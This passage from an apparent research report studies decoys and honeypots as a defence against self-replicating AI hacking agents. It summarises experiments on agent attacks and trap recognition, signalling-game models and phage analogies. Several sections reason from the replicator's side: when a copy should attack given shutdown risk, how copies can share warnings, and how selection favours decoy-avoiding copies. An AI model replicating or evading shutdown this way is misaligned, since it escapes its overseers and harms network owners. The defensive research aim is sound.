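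Ghifiardi tested only two very small models on a single target, and in the main study told the agent where to look. The comparison also couldn't have shown that decoys prevent theft, because hardening had already reduced thefts to zero.

Hardening worked so well here because the defender knew about the only weakness. Mantis, AgentSnare and the isolated copy are meant for flaws that the defender hasn't found and so can't fix. None of the seven studies compared attacks with and without decoys on a system where every known flaw had been fixed but one unknown to the defender remained. That comparison would better test whether decoys add protection.

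### Why the results differ

The four studies from 2026 differ in several ways at once, so their results can't isolate the effect of any one choice, though they do rule out some simple explanations.

| Study | Where the decoy was | Real flaw during the attack | Decoy's behaviour | Real successes without and with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentSnare* | Beside the flaw, but advertised by the real application | Open | Adapts | 29 and 0 of 60 |
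| *AgentTrap* | Beside the flaw | Open | Adapts | 46 and 38 of 48 |
| Roh and colleagues, ARTEX on new tasks | At places an attacker was likely to try | Open until the router confirmed the attacker | Fixed | 15 and 0 of 20 |
| Ghifiardi, main study | In place of the flaw | Closed | Fixed | 20 and 0 of 20 |

Adaptive decoys aren't always better than fixed ones. AgentTrap adapted to the agents but failed to protect its target in most runs, while the fixed plan used by Roh and colleagues kept ARTEX out completely. Roh and colleagues also tested an extended defence in which a language model added decoys during the attack and the router had stricter rules. Compromises by Claude Opus 4.8 fell from five to one, a difference that could be due to chance. ARTEX's result couldn't improve because it had made no compromises under the fixed plan.

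Adaptation probably matters most when the defence has to keep the agent occupied. AgentSnare must do this for the whole run, so a decoy that the agent finds to be empty after two checks is useless. A tripwire needs only one contact, which an empty decoy can provide.

The ease of the real attack matters more when the flaw stays open. Almost every agent in the AgentTrap experiment could exploit the real flaw when there was no defence, and an agent that finds the real flaw first has little reason to try the honeypot. But ease of attack can't fully explain the difference between the two experiments, since Claude Opus 4.6 exploited 13 of 15 undefended applications and none that AgentSnare protected. AgentSnare may also have benefited from offering a whole computer to explore, while AgentTrap offered a single service.

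A decoy's position also affects whether it works. The decoy can replace the real flaw or sit where an agent will look before it finds the flaw. The fake pages worked against ARTEX because it searched widely. The decoys in Ghifiardi's first trial failed because the agent found the real key without having to search.

### From break-ins to new copies

None of these tests measured replication. The agents tried to steal data, exploit a flaw or take control of a machine, but none had to install a copy of itself afterwards.

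All the researchers except Singer and colleagues gave each agent only one system to attack. These single-system experiments show whether an agent chose a decoy or a real flaw within that system, but a replicator also has to choose between machines. The 49.9 per cent of tool calls that AgentSnare absorbed is therefore not a capture share. An agent may need dozens of calls for one attempt on a host, and it may spend half of them on decoys whether or not it eventually takes the real machine.

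A replicator is also harder to fool with false evidence. A fake password can convince an agent whose task is to find a password, but a replicator can check whether its new copy answers questions, as Air and colleagues did. To pass this check, a decoy host would have to run a real model and let only its replies out.

Repeated attempts also favour the replicator. Suppose a defence stops 90 per cent of attempts on a machine, and seven copies each try once. If the attempts are independent, at least one copy gets in 52 per cent of the time. The worm built by Guan and colleagues benefited from such repeated attempts. However, copies of the same model may all fall for the same decoy, and extra attempts would then help much less.

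Finally, a lockout is weaker than the alarm a defender needs against a replicator. Ghifiardi's service refused the attacker's requests but left the agent running on its own machine. His 19 lockouts in 20 sessions therefore can't be used to estimate the alarm probability (δ), the chance that a copy's contact with a decoy leads to that copy being shut down.

Researchers could measure these quantities directly by adding decoy hosts to a network like the one Guan and colleagues used. They would need to record each copy's attempts on real machines and decoys, how many working successors it produced, and how long it survived after touching a decoy. They would also need defenders who find and remove copies during the experiment.

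## Agents that probe, recognise and learn

Most of these experiments used agents with no special knowledge of decoys. An agent that expects decoys can look for signs of one before it attacks, but real machines sometimes show the same signs, so it has to weigh the risk of entering a decoy against the risk of passing up a real host.

### What a suspicious sign is worth

The recognition rate, v, is the fraction of decoys that an agent identifies and skips. The false-rejection rate, f, is the fraction of real hosts that the agent mistakes for decoys and skips. An agent that skipped every machine would have a v of 100 per cent but would never spread, so v means little without f.

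Suppose an agent skips every host that shows a certain suspicious sign and attacks the rest. If decoys make up a share d of the candidates, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a suspicious host really is a decoy:

P(decoy | sign) = dv / (dv + (1 − d)f).

The fraction is the share of all candidates that are decoys with the sign, divided by the share of all candidates that have the sign.

Suppose 100 of an agent's 1,000 candidate hosts are decoys, and a particular sign appears on 60 per cent of decoys and 5 per cent of real hosts. The agent will see the sign on 60 decoys and 45 real hosts. A host with the sign therefore has only a 57 per cent chance of being a decoy, even though the sign is twelve times as common on decoys as on real hosts. Of the 895 hosts without the sign, 40 are decoys, or 4.5 per cent.

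The same sign means much less where decoys are rare. With 10 decoys among the 1,000 candidates, a host that shows the sign has an 11 per cent chance of being a decoy. An agent usually has to guess the share of decoys, and in some places it may be high. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), a study of hacking agents that expect honeypots, cites a census of about 150,000 industrial control devices exposed to the internet. The census estimated that roughly one in five were honeypots or otherwise anomalous.

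### When a copy should attack

Let P be the chance that a host is a decoy, g the expected number of new copies from an attempt on a real host, and ℓ the expected loss from an attempt on a decoy, also counted in copies. An attempt pays on average if

(1 − P)g > Pℓ, which is the same as P < g / (g + ℓ).

The main loss a copy risks is its own shutdown. If contact with a decoy causes this with probability δ (the alarm probability), the expected loss is δ copies, so ℓ = δ. Suppose g is 0.1. If one decoy contact in ten leads to a shutdown, the copy should attack any host that is less than 50 per cent likely to be a decoy. This limit falls to 17 per cent if half of decoy contacts lead to a shutdown, and rises to 83 per cent if only one in fifty does.

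The table applies these limits to the sign in the example.

| Decoys among candidates | Chance that a host is a decoy, with and without the sign | Best choice if δ = 2% | Best choice if δ = 10% | Best choice if δ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% and 0.4% | Attack all | Attack all | Attack all |
| 10% | 57% and 4.5% | Attack all | Skip suspicious hosts | Skip suspicious hosts |
| 50% | 92% and 30% | Skip suspicious hosts | Skip suspicious hosts | Attack none |

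Whether spreading is worthwhile can also depend on recognising decoys. If every contact with a decoy led to a shutdown, the limit on the share of decoys would be 9 per cent. On a network with 10 per cent decoys, a copy that couldn't tell hosts apart would do best to attack nothing, but one that noticed the sign could still gain by attacking the 895 hosts without it.

The rule treats a new copy and a lost one as equally valuable. But a copy that expects defenders to clean its own host within the hour has less to lose, so it should accept targets that look more suspicious.

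A copy should also compare each host with the alternatives. With 10 per cent decoys and a δ of 2 per cent, an attempt on a suspicious host is worth about 0.03 copies after allowing for the risk, and one on an unsuspicious host about 0.09. The copy should therefore attack the unsuspicious hosts first, provided it lasts long enough to reach them. *Spatial clustering of hosts can favor specialist parasites*, a simulation study of phages, finds that a phage benefits from rejecting a poor host when it has a real chance of surviving to meet a better one.

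The rule only describes which choices would produce the most copies, so an AI agent doesn't have to calculate any of this. The defender also chooses how many decoys to plant, so each side's best choice depends on the other's.

### What agents have recognised so far

In September 2026, Cordeiro and colleagues reported that an agent correctly identified 97 per cent of known open-source honeypots when its prompt included knowledge about honeypots, up from 19 per cent. In the same month, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues reported in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* that an agent that weighed its suspicion of honeypots broke into an average of 3.66 real hosts on a budget of $5, compared with 2.33 for an agent that chose at random.

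The *Rouxii* agents with the special prompt also mistook the real service for a decoy only 0.7 per cent of the time. If a replicator told decoys from real hosts as accurately as these agents and skipped every host it judged to be a decoy, about one in 300 of its attempts would go to decoys when they made up a tenth of the candidates.

Such a low figure is unlikely to hold for unfamiliar decoys. The honeypots in the *Rouxii* tests are public programs that researchers have studied for years, and the prompt explained how to interpret what the agents would find. The tests therefore measured how well an agent applies such knowledge, not whether it would recognise a decoy that nobody had described. A replicator would also meet a much wider variety of real machines, including odd and badly configured ones, which could raise its false-rejection rate.

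Xie and colleagues also used known honeypot software, on a network of eight decoys and 12 real hosts. They ran each method three times per budget, so the averages of 3.66 and 2.33 represent totals of 11 and 7 break-ins. An agent that divided its budget equally among the hosts made 9. The choice of targets could have only a limited effect, because the agent could break into at most four of the real hosts.

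The agent recognised half of the decoys before entering them and rejected none of the twelve real hosts. Twelve hosts are too few to establish a low false-rejection rate, because an agent that wrongly rejected one real host in five would still have a 7 per cent chance of accepting all twelve.

### Why a safe decoy must differ somewhere

A defender can change a decoy's visible signs, but can't safely make it identical to a real host, because a copy of the agent could then spread from it. A sealed decoy always differs from a real host in at least one way, since no working copy ever leaves it.

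A copy inside a decoy may take a long time to recognise it, because attempts to spread from real hosts fail too. Suppose the copy starts with a 10 per cent chance of being in a decoy, where every attempt fails, and that one attempt in five succeeds from a real host. After five failures, the chance that it is in a decoy rises to 25 per cent. After ten it is 51 per cent, and after twenty it is 91 per cent. On a better-defended network, where one attempt in fifty succeeds from a real host, it would take 109 failures for the chance to pass 50 per cent. Patching real machines therefore also makes decoys harder to recognise.

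By then the decoy has contained the copy, and what the copy has discovered can help other copies only if it can warn them. An agent benefits more from a difference it can notice before it attacks. The defender has to hide the unavoidable difference until the agent attacks, and keep avoidable differences from revealing the decoy.

A defender could make the decoy more convincing by letting some of the copy's activity reach systems outside the decoy. But this increases leakage, the attempts to spread to other hosts that a copy manages to make from inside a decoy.

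### Recognising a decoy and attacking it anyway

An agent may suspect that a host is a decoy and still attack it. *Hacking the Hackers* (Prinos, Brush and Denton, 2026) summarises a test in which the security company Horizon3.ai gave 21 language models 174 samples of information a hacker might collect, such as lists of files and records from web servers. The models marked the lines they would attack and the lines that looked like traps.

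The models took the bait 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for 47 human security testers in an earlier study. When a model identified a trap while reasoning, it still attacked 73 per cent of the time and avoided the trap only 20 per cent.

Models that noticed more traps were no better at avoiding them. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned traps in 98 per cent of its reasoning and attacked 73 per cent of the traps, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick mentioned them in 10 per cent and attacked 68 per cent. Across all 21 models, the rank correlation between noticing traps and avoiding them was 0.08, close to zero. The recognition rate v counts only decoys that an agent skips, so Claude's rate in this test was at most 27 per cent.

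The entry rule suggests that the models attacked so many traps partly because they had no copy of their own to lose and could mark as many lines as they liked. If there is no penalty for attacking a trap, the best policy is to attack anything that might be real. This would also explain why decoys didn't significantly reduce the models' attention to real flaws, whereas they had reduced people's by 22 per cent. But the human testers answered the same kind of questionnaire and attacked far fewer traps, so the lack of a penalty can't be the whole explanation.

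A model may also detect something and fail to act on it. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* describes a similar failure in models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. The models' internal activity differed between answerable and impossible questions about mathematics and code, but they often answered the impossible ones anyway.

In *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, the security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) points out that each model in the Horizon3.ai test answered a single prompt, without tools or memory. An agent in a real attack can check its suspicions and change its plan.

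There is some evidence of the same gap in live attacks. Roh and colleagues found ten runs in which the hacking framework ARTEX called an item a decoy in its report. In five, it still reported another planted value as genuine. In one case, ARTEX decided that a leaked administrator password was a decoy, then reported a planted key from the same file as a real discovery.

Claude Opus 4.8 reported none of the planted secrets in those experiments, although it had attacked most of the traps in the questionnaire. In the live attacks, it was instructed to distrust conveniently placed shortcuts and check them against the application. It couldn't make those checks in the questionnaire. Whether an agent acts on its recognition of a trap may therefore depend as much on its instructions and tools as on its model.

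According to hrbrmstr, the security company Tracebit found that agents succeeded much less often after being told that decoys might be present. Prinos and colleagues acknowledge that this finding conflicts with their results, and nobody has yet established whether the environment, the prompts or the decoys explain the difference.

Deception still works on recent models, whether or not they recognise it. Tracebit (2026) reported in October that decoys combined with misleading material increased the average running time of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from 9 to 81 minutes. The number of objectives it completed per run fell from 2.4 to 1.1.

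### Learning within one attempt

An agent can improve its judgement during a single attack, without any change to its model's weights, because what it has already read influences its next step.

Several weak signs together can be strong evidence. In the example with 10 per cent decoys, the odds that a host is a decoy start at 1 to 9. A sign that is twelve times as common on decoys as on real machines multiplies these odds by twelve, which raises the chance that the host is a decoy from 10 to 57 per cent. A second sign of the same strength raises it to 94 per cent if the two signs are independent. If both have the same cause, such as an old piece of software that many real machines also run, the second adds little.

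Each check takes time, and the decoy may change in the meantime, as AgentSnare's adaptive decoys did. When the attempt ends, the agent also loses what it has learned unless it has saved a record.

### Learning shared between copies

Copies of an agent that share records can learn from one another's mistakes. ARTEX already has the kind of memory this requires. Roh and colleagues ran all of ARTEX's attacks from one installation, and in 147 of 176 runs its tools returned records from other tasks. In 22 of those runs, some records came from an earlier attack on the same flaw. The researchers weren't testing shared learning and couldn't tell whether the old records helped or misled ARTEX.

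Sharing warnings is especially useful to agents when decoys are identical. If a defender plants 50 decoys of one design, a single warning could make all of them useless against every copy of the agent that receives it. With ten designs of five decoys each, a warning about one design would expose only five decoys.

A fast alarm can let the defender shut down a copy before it warns the others about a decoy. Suppose copies recognise a decoy in half of their contacts with one. Without an alarm, the group receives its first warning after an average of two contacts. If the defender shuts down 80 per cent of the copies before they can send anything, only one contact in ten produces a warning, so the first arrives after an average of ten.

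The other copies may still learn something when a new copy goes silent. Suppose a new copy in a sealed decoy never reports back, while one on a real host fails to report one time in five because of a fault or a clean-up. If 10 per cent of hosts are decoys, one silent copy raises the chance that its host is a decoy to 36 per cent. If two copies go silent on separate machines that the group knows are the same type, the chance that this type is a decoy rises to 74 per cent. A defender who reuses a decoy design therefore lets the group learn more from silence.

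Shared learning also spreads errors. If one copy wrongly lists a common type of server as a decoy, every copy that trusts the list will skip real hosts of that type.

### Selection among copies

Decoys can also change how a population of agents chooses targets, even if the copies neither remember nor communicate. If copies differ in how they choose targets and pass these differences on, the ones that avoid decoys will leave more successors.

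In *Optimal Foraging by Bacteriophages through Host Avoidance*, Heineman, Springman and Bull (2008) showed this with T7, a phage that infects several strains of the bacterium *E. coli*. They used bacteria that lacked a protein T7 needs to reproduce, so a phage that infected one of these cells left no offspring. They mixed these lethal cells with normal bacteria of another strain and let the phages reproduce, repeatedly transferring them to fresh cells.

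In one experiment, 95 per cent of the cells in each flask were lethal. In another, which used a different lethal strain, the researchers often exposed the phages to lethal cells alone before adding normal ones. In both experiments, the phages evolved to avoid most of the lethal cells while still attaching well to normal ones.

Each evolved phage had a single change in the protein that forms its tail fibres, which it uses to attach to a cell. The researchers put one of these changes into an ordinary phage, and it became as selective as the evolved one. They didn't test the other change by itself.

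They then mixed equal numbers of choosy and ordinary phages and let them compete for two hours. The poor hosts could still produce some phages, but an antibiotic made them less productive. The good hosts were resistant to it.

| Conditions | Which phage did better |
|---|---|
| Many poor hosts, high dose of antibiotic | Choosy |
| Many poor hosts, low dose of antibiotic | Ordinary |
| Many poor hosts, very few good hosts | Ordinary |
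| Few poor hosts | Ordinary |
| Good hosts only | Ordinary |

The first three results fit the entry rule, since rejecting a host is worthwhile only if the host is bad enough and a better one is available. The result with few poor hosts contradicted the researchers' model, in which the number of poor hosts shouldn't affect whether being choosy helps.

The test with good hosts alone suggests why the model failed. The choosy phage fell from 50 to 38 per cent of the population in two hours, probably because its altered tail fibres also attached less readily to good hosts. This is equivalent to a false-rejection rate, and the benefit of avoiding poor hosts outweighed it only when there were many of them. The phage that had evolved to avoid the other lethal strain showed no such loss of attachment, so the loss isn't inevitable.

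Heineman and colleagues suggest that viruses could in this way escape deliberate ecological traps, including trap cells like those used against phi-6. But selection doesn't always produce the predicted behaviour. In *Optimal Foraging Predicts the Ecology but Not the Evolution of Host Specialization*, Guyader and Burch (2008) kept the phage φX174 among dense hosts. Their model predicted that selection would favour choosiness under these conditions, but the phage didn't evolve to be choosy.

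The more attempts decoys absorb, the faster selection favours AI copies that can avoid them. Suppose one copy in a thousand avoids all decoys without rejecting real hosts, and passes this ability on. If decoys take half of the other copies' attempts, that copy produces twice as many successors as each of the others, and its descendants equal the rest in number after about ten generations. If decoys take only a tenth of attempts, this takes about 66 generations.

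At an hour per generation, ten generations would take less than half a day, provided enough hosts remained to occupy. But selection has little effect among identical copies. It would matter more if copies rewrote their successors' instructions or installed different models. Even then, a shared warning could change the behaviour of existing copies within minutes, without any of them having to reproduce.

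### Variety and renewal

A copy can use what it has learned about decoys only if the next decoy resembles those it knows. Defenders often make recognition easier by leaving old honeypots in place. Cordeiro and colleagues cite an internet-wide study that identified 7,605 honeypots and found that 27 per cent had not been updated in the previous 31 months.

Automation has made it cheaper to design decoys individually. Planning the decoys for one web application typically cost Roh and colleagues $2.00 to $2.40 and took 7 to 16 minutes. That excludes the cost of running and monitoring them.

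*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to keep improving traps after their first use. AI agents help build new traps, test them on attacking agents, and revise them using records of the attacks and the attackers' feedback. The traps are meant to identify the model behind an attack. Two of them identified the correct model, out of 15 candidates, in 90 to 92 per cent of cases. A defender who knows the model could choose decoys that have worked against it before.

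How often a defender should replace a decoy depends on how quickly agents learn to recognise it. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each day that an agent's copies learn to recognise a design, which then stops working until the defender replaces it. A defender who replaces the design every 30 days has a working decoy 32 per cent of the time. Replacing it weekly raises this to 75 per cent.

New designs also have to resemble real machines. Fifty different-looking decoys are still easy to avoid if none of them resembles anything else on the network. In the original example, the suspicious sign appeared on 60 per cent of decoys and 5 per cent of real hosts. If the defender chose a design whose features also appeared on 30 per cent of real hosts, only 18 per cent of the hosts with those features would be decoys. A copy that skipped them all would miss 270 real hosts to avoid 60 decoys.

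## Disguise, suspicion and deterrence

A defender can disguise real machines as decoys and decoys as real machines, so an agent that knows this can't trust the appearance of either. Carroll and Grosu (2011), in *A Game Theoretic Investigation of Deception in Network Security*, modelled this contest as a signalling game, in which one player knows something and sends a signal about it, and the other sees only the signal before acting.

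### The signalling game

The game has two players, a defender and an attacker. Each system on the network is randomly either a normal system or a honeypot, in proportions that both players know. The defender knows each system's type and can make it look like either one. The attacker sees only the appearance and has to guess the type. The game is in equilibrium when neither player can do better by changing strategy alone and the attacker's beliefs fit the defender's strategy.

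Pawlick and Zhu (2015), in *Deception by Design*, analysed a version in which the attacker either attacks or withdraws. Their sample payoffs make hitting a honeypot worse for the attacker than a successful attack is good:

| What happens | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on a normal system | +15 | −10 |
| Attack on a honeypot | −22 | +5 |
| Withdrawal from a normal system | 0 | +1 |
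| Withdrawal from a honeypot | 0 | 0 |

This game has no equilibrium in which all systems look like what they are. If they did, the attacker would attack the normal systems and avoid the honeypots, so the defender would do better to make the normal systems look like honeypots. In the equilibria that Pawlick and Zhu derived, the defender gives all systems the same appearance and the attacker ignores it.

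The attacker's choice then depends only on the share of honeypots, h. Under the entry rule from the previous section, with a gain of 15 and a loss of 22, an attack is worth 15(1 − h) − 22h on average, which is positive if h is below 15/37, or about 40.5 per cent. With 40 per cent honeypots, the attacker attacks every system and the defender averages −4 per system, but with 41 per cent, the attacker withdraws from every system and the defender averages +0.59.

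Now suppose the attacker can also test a system before deciding whether to attack, and the test is always right. The attacker then attacks only the normal systems, but each test subtracts 3 from its payoff.

| Share of honeypots | Attack at once | Test first | Withdraw | Attacker's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.3 | 10.5 | 0 | Attack |
| 40% | 0.2 | 6.0 | 0 | Test |
| 60% | −7.2 | 3.0 | 0 | Test |
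| 85% | −16.5 | −0.8 | 0 | Withdraw |

Testing is the attacker's best choice when honeypots make up between about 14 and 80 per cent of systems. It doubles the share of honeypots that the defender needs to deter an attack. With 60 per cent honeypots, testing lowers the defender's average payoff from +0.4 to −4, because the attacker finds every normal system. Testing would never be worthwhile if it reduced the attacker's payoff by more than about 8.9.

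Pawlick and Zhu found that a defender sometimes does better against an attacker who has a free but fallible way of detecting disguises than against one who can't detect them at all. False alarms can cause this. Suppose all systems look normal, 40 per cent are honeypots, and the detector flags 80 per cent of the honeypots and half of the normal systems. The attacker's best strategy is to skip every flagged system, which spares half of the normal ones. The detector raises the defender's average payoff from −4 to −2.3 and the attacker's from 0.2 to 2.7.

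These choices wouldn't last if both players kept adjusting. With this detector and this share of honeypots, Pawlick and Zhu found no equilibrium in which both players follow fixed rules. Each would have to vary its behaviour at random to stay unpredictable.

Most of these models also cover only one round. In *Deception-Based Game Theoretical Approach to Mitigate DoS Attacks*, Çeker, Zhuang and colleagues (2016) modeled an attacker who could attack, retreat or observe. They found that observing was never the best choice, because the attacker had no later turn. This result doesn't carry over to a replicator, because one copy can observe a machine and another can attack it later. *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (2025) covers a game with many rounds. It proves that players who learn from each other's past moves settle on the equilibrium that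 is best for the defender, provided the share of honeypots stays close to its optimum.

### How valuable a decoy should look

The signalling game has only two appearances, but real servers also differ in how valuable they look. In *Game Theoretic Model of Strategic Honeypot Selection in Computer Networks*, Píbil, Lisý and colleagues (2012) describe a network with two real servers, worth 4 and 3 to an attacker, and one honeypot. If the honeypot looks worth 5, a naive attacker will choose it, but a sophisticated one may decide it is "too good to be true" and attack the server worth 4.

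The smallest version of their game can be solved by hand. It has one real server, equally likely to be worth 1 or 2, and one honeypot that the defender can make look like a server of either value. The attacker picks one machine and gains its value if it is real or nothing if it is the honeypot. Without the honeypot, the attacker would gain 1.5 on average.

| Defender's rule for the honeypot | Average gain of an attacker who always picks the highest value | Average gain of an attacker who knows the rule |
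|---|---|---|
| Always make it look worth 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Make it look like the real server | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The most tempting honeypot works best against a naive attacker. But an attacker who knows that the honeypot always looks worth 2 can pick out the real server whenever the two machines look different. Making the honeypot look like the real server removes this weakness, though it protects less well against the naive attacker.

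Píbil and colleagues also computed the best strategies for a network of five real servers, worth 1 to 4 each, and up to five honeypots. If the defender made every honeypot look as valuable as possible, adding more than one brought almost no further benefit. Under the best strategy, the defender chose the honeypots' apparent values at random, and the attacker's gain kept falling as honeypots were added. The defender mostly imitated valuable servers and hardly ever the least valuable ones, but imitated mid-value servers more often when there were many honeypots.

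When the attacker could probe the servers three times before attacking, the defender's best strategy shifted back towards the most valuable disguise. A probe correctly identified a real server 90 per cent of the time and a honeypot 70 per cent of the time. The strategy may have shifted because an attacker who has checked a tempting server is more willing to believe it is real.

The attacker in this model knows how many honeypots there are and which kinds of network are common. An AI agent may know neither, so tempting decoys may work better for a defender who has seen no sign that agents expect decoys. Ordinary-looking decoys are safer once agents become suspicious.

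### Real systems that look like decoys

Suspicion can also protect real machines. In *Defending Cyberspace with Fake Honeypots*, Rowe, Custy and Duong (2007) proposed "fake honeypots", which are ordinary systems given the signs of a honeypot. The owner could plant the names of known honeypot tools, slow some replies, or move files elsewhere so that the machine looks little used. An attacker who wants to avoid honeypots would then leave, and the owner wouldn't have to run any monitoring.

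Rowe and colleagues estimated how suspicious an attacker must be before leaving makes sense. In their example, inspecting a machine takes 1 minute and breaking in takes 30, so starting again elsewhere takes 31 minutes. If a honeypot is worth a fifth as much to the attacker as a normal machine, a machine with a 50 per cent chance of being a honeypot is worth 60 per cent as much as a normal one. With a small allowance for the harm of being watched, this means the attacker should leave if more than about 18 minutes of work remain.

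The signs therefore have to convince the attacker within the first 13 minutes. Rowe and colleagues suggest that making the attacker half certain after 60 per cent of the attack would be enough. But only about 12 minutes would remain by then, and under their rule the attacker should stay and finish.

Fake honeypots work best when they are rare. If they make up 10 per cent of all machines, an attacker should check whether an apparent honeypot is fake only if the check takes less than about 26 seconds. If they make up half, checking is usually worthwhile.

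Rowe and colleagues also ran real honeypots on the internet for 46 weeks and gradually made them more obvious. Attacks declined, but this is weak evidence that the signs scared attackers away. New machines attract extra attention, so attacks could have declined anyway, and the researchers had no matching machines without the signs for comparison. Attacks also rose after interruptions in service. In *Thwarting Cyber-Attack Reconnaissance with Inconsistency and Deception*, Rowe and Goh later altered the network traffic of attackers visiting a honeypot. The attackers clearly reacted, but not always in ways that helped the defender.

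A defender can also replace a decoy that attackers have already recognised with a real system. *Honeypot Deception Tactics* suggests that attackers may then avoid the real system, mistaking it for the decoy. This could work well against copies of an agent that share a list of suspected decoys' addresses.

### When easy targets look suspicious

A real host that agents avoid because it looks like a decoy is the equivalent of a perceptual trap in ecology, a good habitat that animals avoid. If enough decoys imitate neglected machines, agents may start to avoid every machine that looks neglected, including real hosts whose owners have changed nothing.

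The network from the first section shows how many decoys this might take. Attempts succeeded 2 per cent of the time on its 90 guarded machines and 20 per cent of the time on its 10 neglected ones. If the defender adds decoys that a copy can't tell apart from the neglected machines, the copy should switch to the guarded machines once the risk of meeting a decoy outweighs the better chance of success.

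| Chance that contact with a decoy leads to the copy's shutdown | Decoys needed to make a copy avoid all neglected-looking machines |
|---|---|
| 0% | 91 |
| 10% | 16 |
| 50% | 4 |

With a reliable alarm, four decoys can therefore protect ten badly guarded machines. Without any alarm, protecting them takes 91 decoys, because a copy that meets a decoy loses only that attempt. A copy that avoids the badly guarded machines still exists, but most of its attempts on better-guarded machines will fail.

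This kind of mistake can last a long time because a copy that skips a good host doesn't learn what it missed, though one that enters a decoy may eventually discover its mistake. The protection lasts until some copy tries a neglected-looking machine anyway and finds that it is real.

A defender can combine both disguises. *Concealing Cyber-Decoys* presents a game in which the defender can spend resources to change the features of real objects, decoys, or both, to make them harder for attackers to tell apart. If a decoy can't imitate some feature of a real server, it may be easier to remove that feature from the server.

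### What a warning does to people and to AI agents

Deterrence works only if attackers change their behaviour when they think decoys may be present. In the Tularosa study, researchers assigned 130 professional red-teamers, who attack networks to test their security, to networks with or without decoys, and warned some in each group about possible deception. According to Cordeiro and colleagues' summary of the results, the warned red-teamers made less progress and put in more effort, even when they couldn't reliably identify the decoys.

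Cordeiro and colleagues attribute the effect in one passage to the warning alone and in another to decoys combined with cues of uncertainty. The difference matters to a defender who hopes to benefit from announcing decoys without planting any.

The Honeyquest study measured the effect of the traps themselves, using a questionnaire about material an attacker might find. Its 47 participants included professionals and people from hacking contests. When the material included traps, their chance of identifying a true security risk fell by about 22 per cent on average. This shows that traps divert attention, but it doesn't show how much they would delay a real intrusion, because the participants weren't attacking a live network.

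Tests with AI agents have given less consistent results. Tracebit reported that warning agents about decoys made them much less successful, which resembles the Tularosa result. The AgentSnare experiments can't confirm this finding, because agents failed against every protected application whether or not they expected decoys.

The guidance that helped Cordeiro and colleagues' agents recognise honeypots both warned them and explained the signs to look for. Agents without this guidance encountered nearly the same signs as those with it, but usually failed to treat them as evidence of deception.

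An agent warned only that some machines are decoys may therefore doubt everything it finds, but if it also knows what the decoys look like, it can avoid them and trust the rest. Publicly naming the honeypot software in use would give attackers some of the knowledge that the guidance supplied.

### Announcing decoys or keeping them secret

A defender who announces decoys hopes that attackers will stay away, or at least waste time checking for them. Suppose a copy of an agent needs 50 minutes for each attempt on a host and has an expected lifetime of ten hours, which is enough for 12 attempts. If the announcement leads it to check each host for 10 minutes first, it has time for only 10 attempts, even if the network contains no decoys.

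Keeping decoys secret gives the defender a better chance of catching a copy of the agent, because an agent that doesn't expect decoys has no reason to check for them. The defender may learn the agent's methods from a captured copy or use it to find other copies.

Under the payoffs in the signalling game, whether the defender should announce its honeypots or keep them secret depends on what share of systems they make up. Suppose the attacker can't test systems, believes an honest announcement, and otherwise assumes there are no honeypots and attacks everything. When honeypots make up 40 per cent of systems or less, an honest announcement makes no difference because the attacker still attacks. Between 41 and 68 per cent, the defender does better by announcing the honeypots. Above 69 per cent, secrecy is better because so many attacks hit honeypots that what the defender learns outweighs the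 damage.

Whether secrecy is better than an honest announcement depends heavily on how much the defender gains from each capture. If observing an attack on a honeypot were worth 50 instead of 5, secrecy would be better at every share of honeypots that could deter the attacker if announced honestly. Capturing an AI replicator could be worth that much if it helped the defender find and remove many other copies.

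A defender could also exaggerate how many honeypots it has. With only 20 per cent honeypots, a defender who persuaded the attacker that there were 50 per cent would raise its average payoff from −7 to +0.8. Rowe and colleagues likewise think that spreading stories about fake honeypots would bring some of the benefit of installing them, even if nobody did. But a defender with no decoys can make the same claim just as easily, so a sensible attacker will discount it unless other evidence supports it.

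Announcing decoys also deters an agent only if it would lose enough by being captured. In the previous section's example, where an attempt on a real host produced an average of 0.1 new copies, the share of decoys needed to keep an agent away ranged from 17 to 83 per cent, depending on how often contact with a decoy led to a shutdown.

Deterrence is even weaker if copies can share what they learn. In the same example, one host has a 57 per cent chance of being a decoy. If contact with a decoy leads to a shutdown 10 per cent of the time, attacking this host reduces the number of copies by an average of 0.014, so a copy working alone should skip it.

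But suppose the group can see other hosts of the same type, and hosts of this type are either all decoys or all real. The attempt has a 4.3 per cent chance of producing a working copy, which would prove that the others are real and worth attacking. If there are at least four others, the attempt is worth the risk for the group. A replicator that treats its copies as expendable therefore has reason to test hosts that would deter a single agent.

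| Question | Favours announcing decoys | Favours secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| What does capture cost the agent? | Its own host, or access that all copies need | One failed attempt |
| How easily can it check a host? | Checks are slow or unreliable | Checks are quick and accurate |
| Are its copies expendable? | No, or they can't share results | Yes, and they share results |
| What does the defender want most? | To keep the agent away | To catch it and find other copies |

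A defender can announce that decoys exist without revealing where they are or what they look like. In the smallest game from Píbil and colleagues, the attacker knew that exactly one of the two machines was a honeypot, but the best disguise still cut the attacker's average gain from 1.5 to 0.75.

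## How decoys change the spread matrix

A decoy can slow the spread of AI copies by absorbing attempts that would otherwise reach real hosts, and by raising an alarm that leads to the shutdown of the copy that touched it. The two effects can be compared by how much each lowers the reproduction number R, which is calculated from the spread matrix. All figures for AI copies here are illustrative unless they come from a named experiment.

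### One type of host

Take a network on which all real hosts are alike. After each attempt on a new host, there is a chance m that defenders find and remove the copy that made it, for reasons unrelated to decoys. Each attempt on a real host has a chance s of producing a new copy. With m = 0.02, a copy makes an average of 1/m = 50 attempts, and with s = 0.04 these produce two new copies:

R = s / m = 0.04 / 0.02 = 2.

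*SODEXO* (2012) is an early model of decoy accounts planted among hijacked accounts on a social network. It has a threshold of the same form. The hijacked accounts die out if clean-up removes them faster than new ones join.

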